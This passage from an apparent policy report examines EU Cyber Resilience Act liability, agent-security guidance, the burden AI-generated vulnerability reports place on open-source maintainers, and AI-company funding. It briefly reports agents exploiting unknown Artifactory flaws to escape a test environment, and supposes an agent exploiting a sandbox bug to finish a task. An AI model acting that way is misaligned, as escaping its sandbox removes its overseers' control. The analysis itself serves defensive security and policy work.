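- **The bank downloads the free version itself.** There is then no manufacturer. The maintainers may fix the bug within hours, but nobody has to, and no authority can fine anyone under the Act.
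- **The code works, but the network policy is off.** If the vendor shipped it that way, it may have broken the rule on secure defaults. If the bank turned it off, this is the bank's problem.
- **No attacker is involved, and the agent exploits the bug by itself.** The duty to report an exploited flaw mentions a "malicious actor", and it isn't clear that an agent trying to finish a task counts as one. But manufacturers also have to report severe incidents, for which no malice is needed.

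The last case resembles what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in JFrog's Artifactory to get out of their test environment. The reporting duty hadn't started then, but if the same thing happened now, JFrog, as Artifactory's manufacturer, would probably have to report it. The Act wouldn't require OpenAI to report it, because OpenAI was using the product, not selling it.

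Under the Act, a report doesn't by itself increase the reporter's liability. This is one advantage over the SAFE draft, which offers companies no legal protection. The Act also lets anyone report a near miss, but ENISA's website doesn't accept voluntary reports yet.

A fine wouldn't compensate anyone for the leak. The EU's revised directive on liability for defective products covers software, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies it to products sold after December 8, 2026. The directive lets individuals claim for certain kinds of harm, so it would be of little use to the bank, which would have to rely on its contract with the vendor. It also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

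### Government advice on agents

The Act treats an agent's sandbox like any other software. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and four foreign counterparts issued joint guidance specifically for companies that use agents, but it is voluntary. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Joint Guidance on AI Agent Security Carves a Path to International Standards* says the guidance lists dozens of best practices and signals that governments now expect more. A company that ignores it might find that decision hard to explain after an incident, but the maintainers of the software the company runs don't have this worry because the guidance isn't addressed to them.

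NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, is more directly relevant to upstream projects. It encourages industry standards and open-source protocols for agents and supports research on agent security and identity. MCP's maintainers could take part and adopt the results, but NIST can't require them to do either.

Such advice becomes binding on a vendor when a buyer puts it in a contract. The Cyber Resilience Act explicitly allows public and private buyers to ask for more than the legal minimum. A bank could require its vendor to follow the joint guidance, and the vendor would then have to find or write the missing features, probably with the help of the upstream maintainers.

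### More reports than maintainers can read

The people who would fix the bank's sandbox already have too much to do. AI tools can produce hundreds of vulnerability reports at once, and Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate each one.

Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that monthly reports and inquiries to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine to roughly 70. If each took one to eight hours, the work would have grown from 9–72 hours a month to 70–560. The upper figure is more than three full-time jobs. Some inquiries surely take only minutes, so the real workload is probably lower, but a small team would struggle with even half of those 560 hours.

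At first the main problem was the quality of the reports. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because the project was receiving so many poor AI-written reports. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that this changed in the spring, when better models began to find many real flaws. Stenberg has since come to see the value of AI tools. But good reports can create more work for maintainers than bad ones, because each real flaw needs a fix, a test and a release.

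Many reports are also duplicates. In May, Torvalds called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were finding the same flaws with the same tools. Maintainers have to read each report to know whether it is a duplicate.

Aniszczyk and colleagues advise projects to set conditions for reports, such as a demonstration of the flaw, a proposed fix and a test that would catch the flaw if it returned. "Fixes are more important than findings," they write. They also suggest using AI to sort reports and find duplicates.

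They also recommend that each project publish a threat model listing the configurations it doesn't consider safe, so that maintainers can quickly close reports about them. Agent Sandbox's maintainers could use this to dismiss reports of escapes from sandboxes without gVisor or Kata. MCP's security policy already does something similar by stating that a local connection is not a sandbox. Publishing these limits is honest and saves time, but it also makes it easier for maintainers to leave an unsafe default in place, because they have a ready answer to every report about it.

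Projects have set rules for AI-written code too. Kubernetes has published guidance for contributors on using AI. The Linux kernel's documentation allows AI-assisted contributions but bars AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that a developer has the right to submit the code. A person must review the code, sign it and take full responsibility. The contribution should also carry an "Assisted-by" line that names the tool and model.

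These rules settle who is responsible for a bad change, and they let maintainers see how much code comes from AI. They don't reduce the number of changes, and they depend on contributors' honesty, since reviewers can't reliably recognize AI-written code. If the coding agent in this report's example fixed a kernel bug, its developer would have to understand the fix well enough to sign it. A developer in a hurry could sign it without that understanding, leaving the maintainer to do the first careful review.

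The Cyber Resilience Act may add to maintainers' workload. Vendors will have to look for flaws in the open-source components they use and report them upstream. The duty to share fixes should help, especially since, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition, the Commission's guidance lets vendors use a project's normal channels. But Aniszczyk and colleagues expect some vendors to create their own versions of projects rather than wait for overloaded maintainers. An agent sandbox could then have several versions with different fixes and defaults. Operators would have trouble telling which version is safe, and each vendor would have to maintain code it used to share.

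### Who pays for the work

AI companies have begun to pay for some of this. One of the main channels is Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project that funds security work in important open-source projects. It started in 2022 with $5 million from Microsoft and Google. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage.

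In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws. It also announced $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, and up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The $2.5 million may overlap with the March grants. The credits are worth far more than the cash, but maintainers can spend them only on Anthropic's model.

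CNCF's security audit of Kubernetes cost $250,000, so $12.5 million would pay for 50 such audits. The money is a real help to the projects chosen, but thousands of others also need people to read reports every year.

Commercial programs have received larger sums. IBM and Red Hat's Project Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, 400 times the March grants, but a Red Hat engineer told Poireault that it is meant to serve Red Hat's business customers. Other projects will benefit if Red Hat sends its fixes upstream. A security officer at Chainguard, which runs a similar program called Athena, said banks had contacted the company after AI models found flaws that the banks weren't equipped to fix.

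The Linux Foundation announced its own program, Akrites, at the end of June. It is one of at least five efforts to help fix flaws faster that companies and foundations announced within about two months. Maintainers will benefit most if Akrites brings them tested fixes and people to review them, but their backlog will grow if it mainly brings more findings.

Most upstream developers also lack the AI tools that researchers use to find flaws in their code, Aniszczyk and colleagues write. The foundations have arranged free access to one commercial security tool for qualifying projects and hope to add more tools.

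It seems fair for AI companies to pay a good part of these costs, because their models produce many of the reports and their agents depend on the kernel, Kubernetes and gVisor for protection. But the flaws existed before the models found them, and every company that uses the software benefits from the fixes, so vendors and operators such as the bank should pay too. The grants so far look small compared with the work, although nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total cost.

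Under the Act, funding from manufacturers doesn't by itself make an open-source project commercial, though regular funding can help bring the project's foundation under the light rules for stewards. Individual maintainers can accept donations and, under the Commission's guidance, sell support separately. If they charge for the software itself, they become manufacturers, with all the duties and possible fines. The European Union also allows for voluntary security assessments of open-source projects, which users or vendors could pay for. The Linux Foundation suggests that its projects consider taking part.

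It is harder to judge whether this money makes communities dependent on AI companies. There is no clear sign that a donor has used a grant to stop a safeguard, and distributing the money through a foundation makes it harder for one company to attach conditions. Kernel maintainers turned down Google's changes for gVisor even though Google is a major supporter of Linux, so money doesn't guarantee that a community will do what a company wants.

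Companies have more influence through the people they employ, as in the dispute over MCP's local servers. A safeguard that AI companies find inconvenient may fail even without opposition if nobody is paid to write it and argue for it over several years, as with Frazelle's seccomp proposal.

Credits for a company's model create a more direct dependence. A project that uses them to sort its reports would lose that help if the company ended the program or changed its prices, but the reports would keep coming. Grants that pay maintainers' salaries for several years and let them choose their own tools would avoid this problem. They would also pay for work that has little to do with finding flaws, such as testing which applications a stricter default would break.
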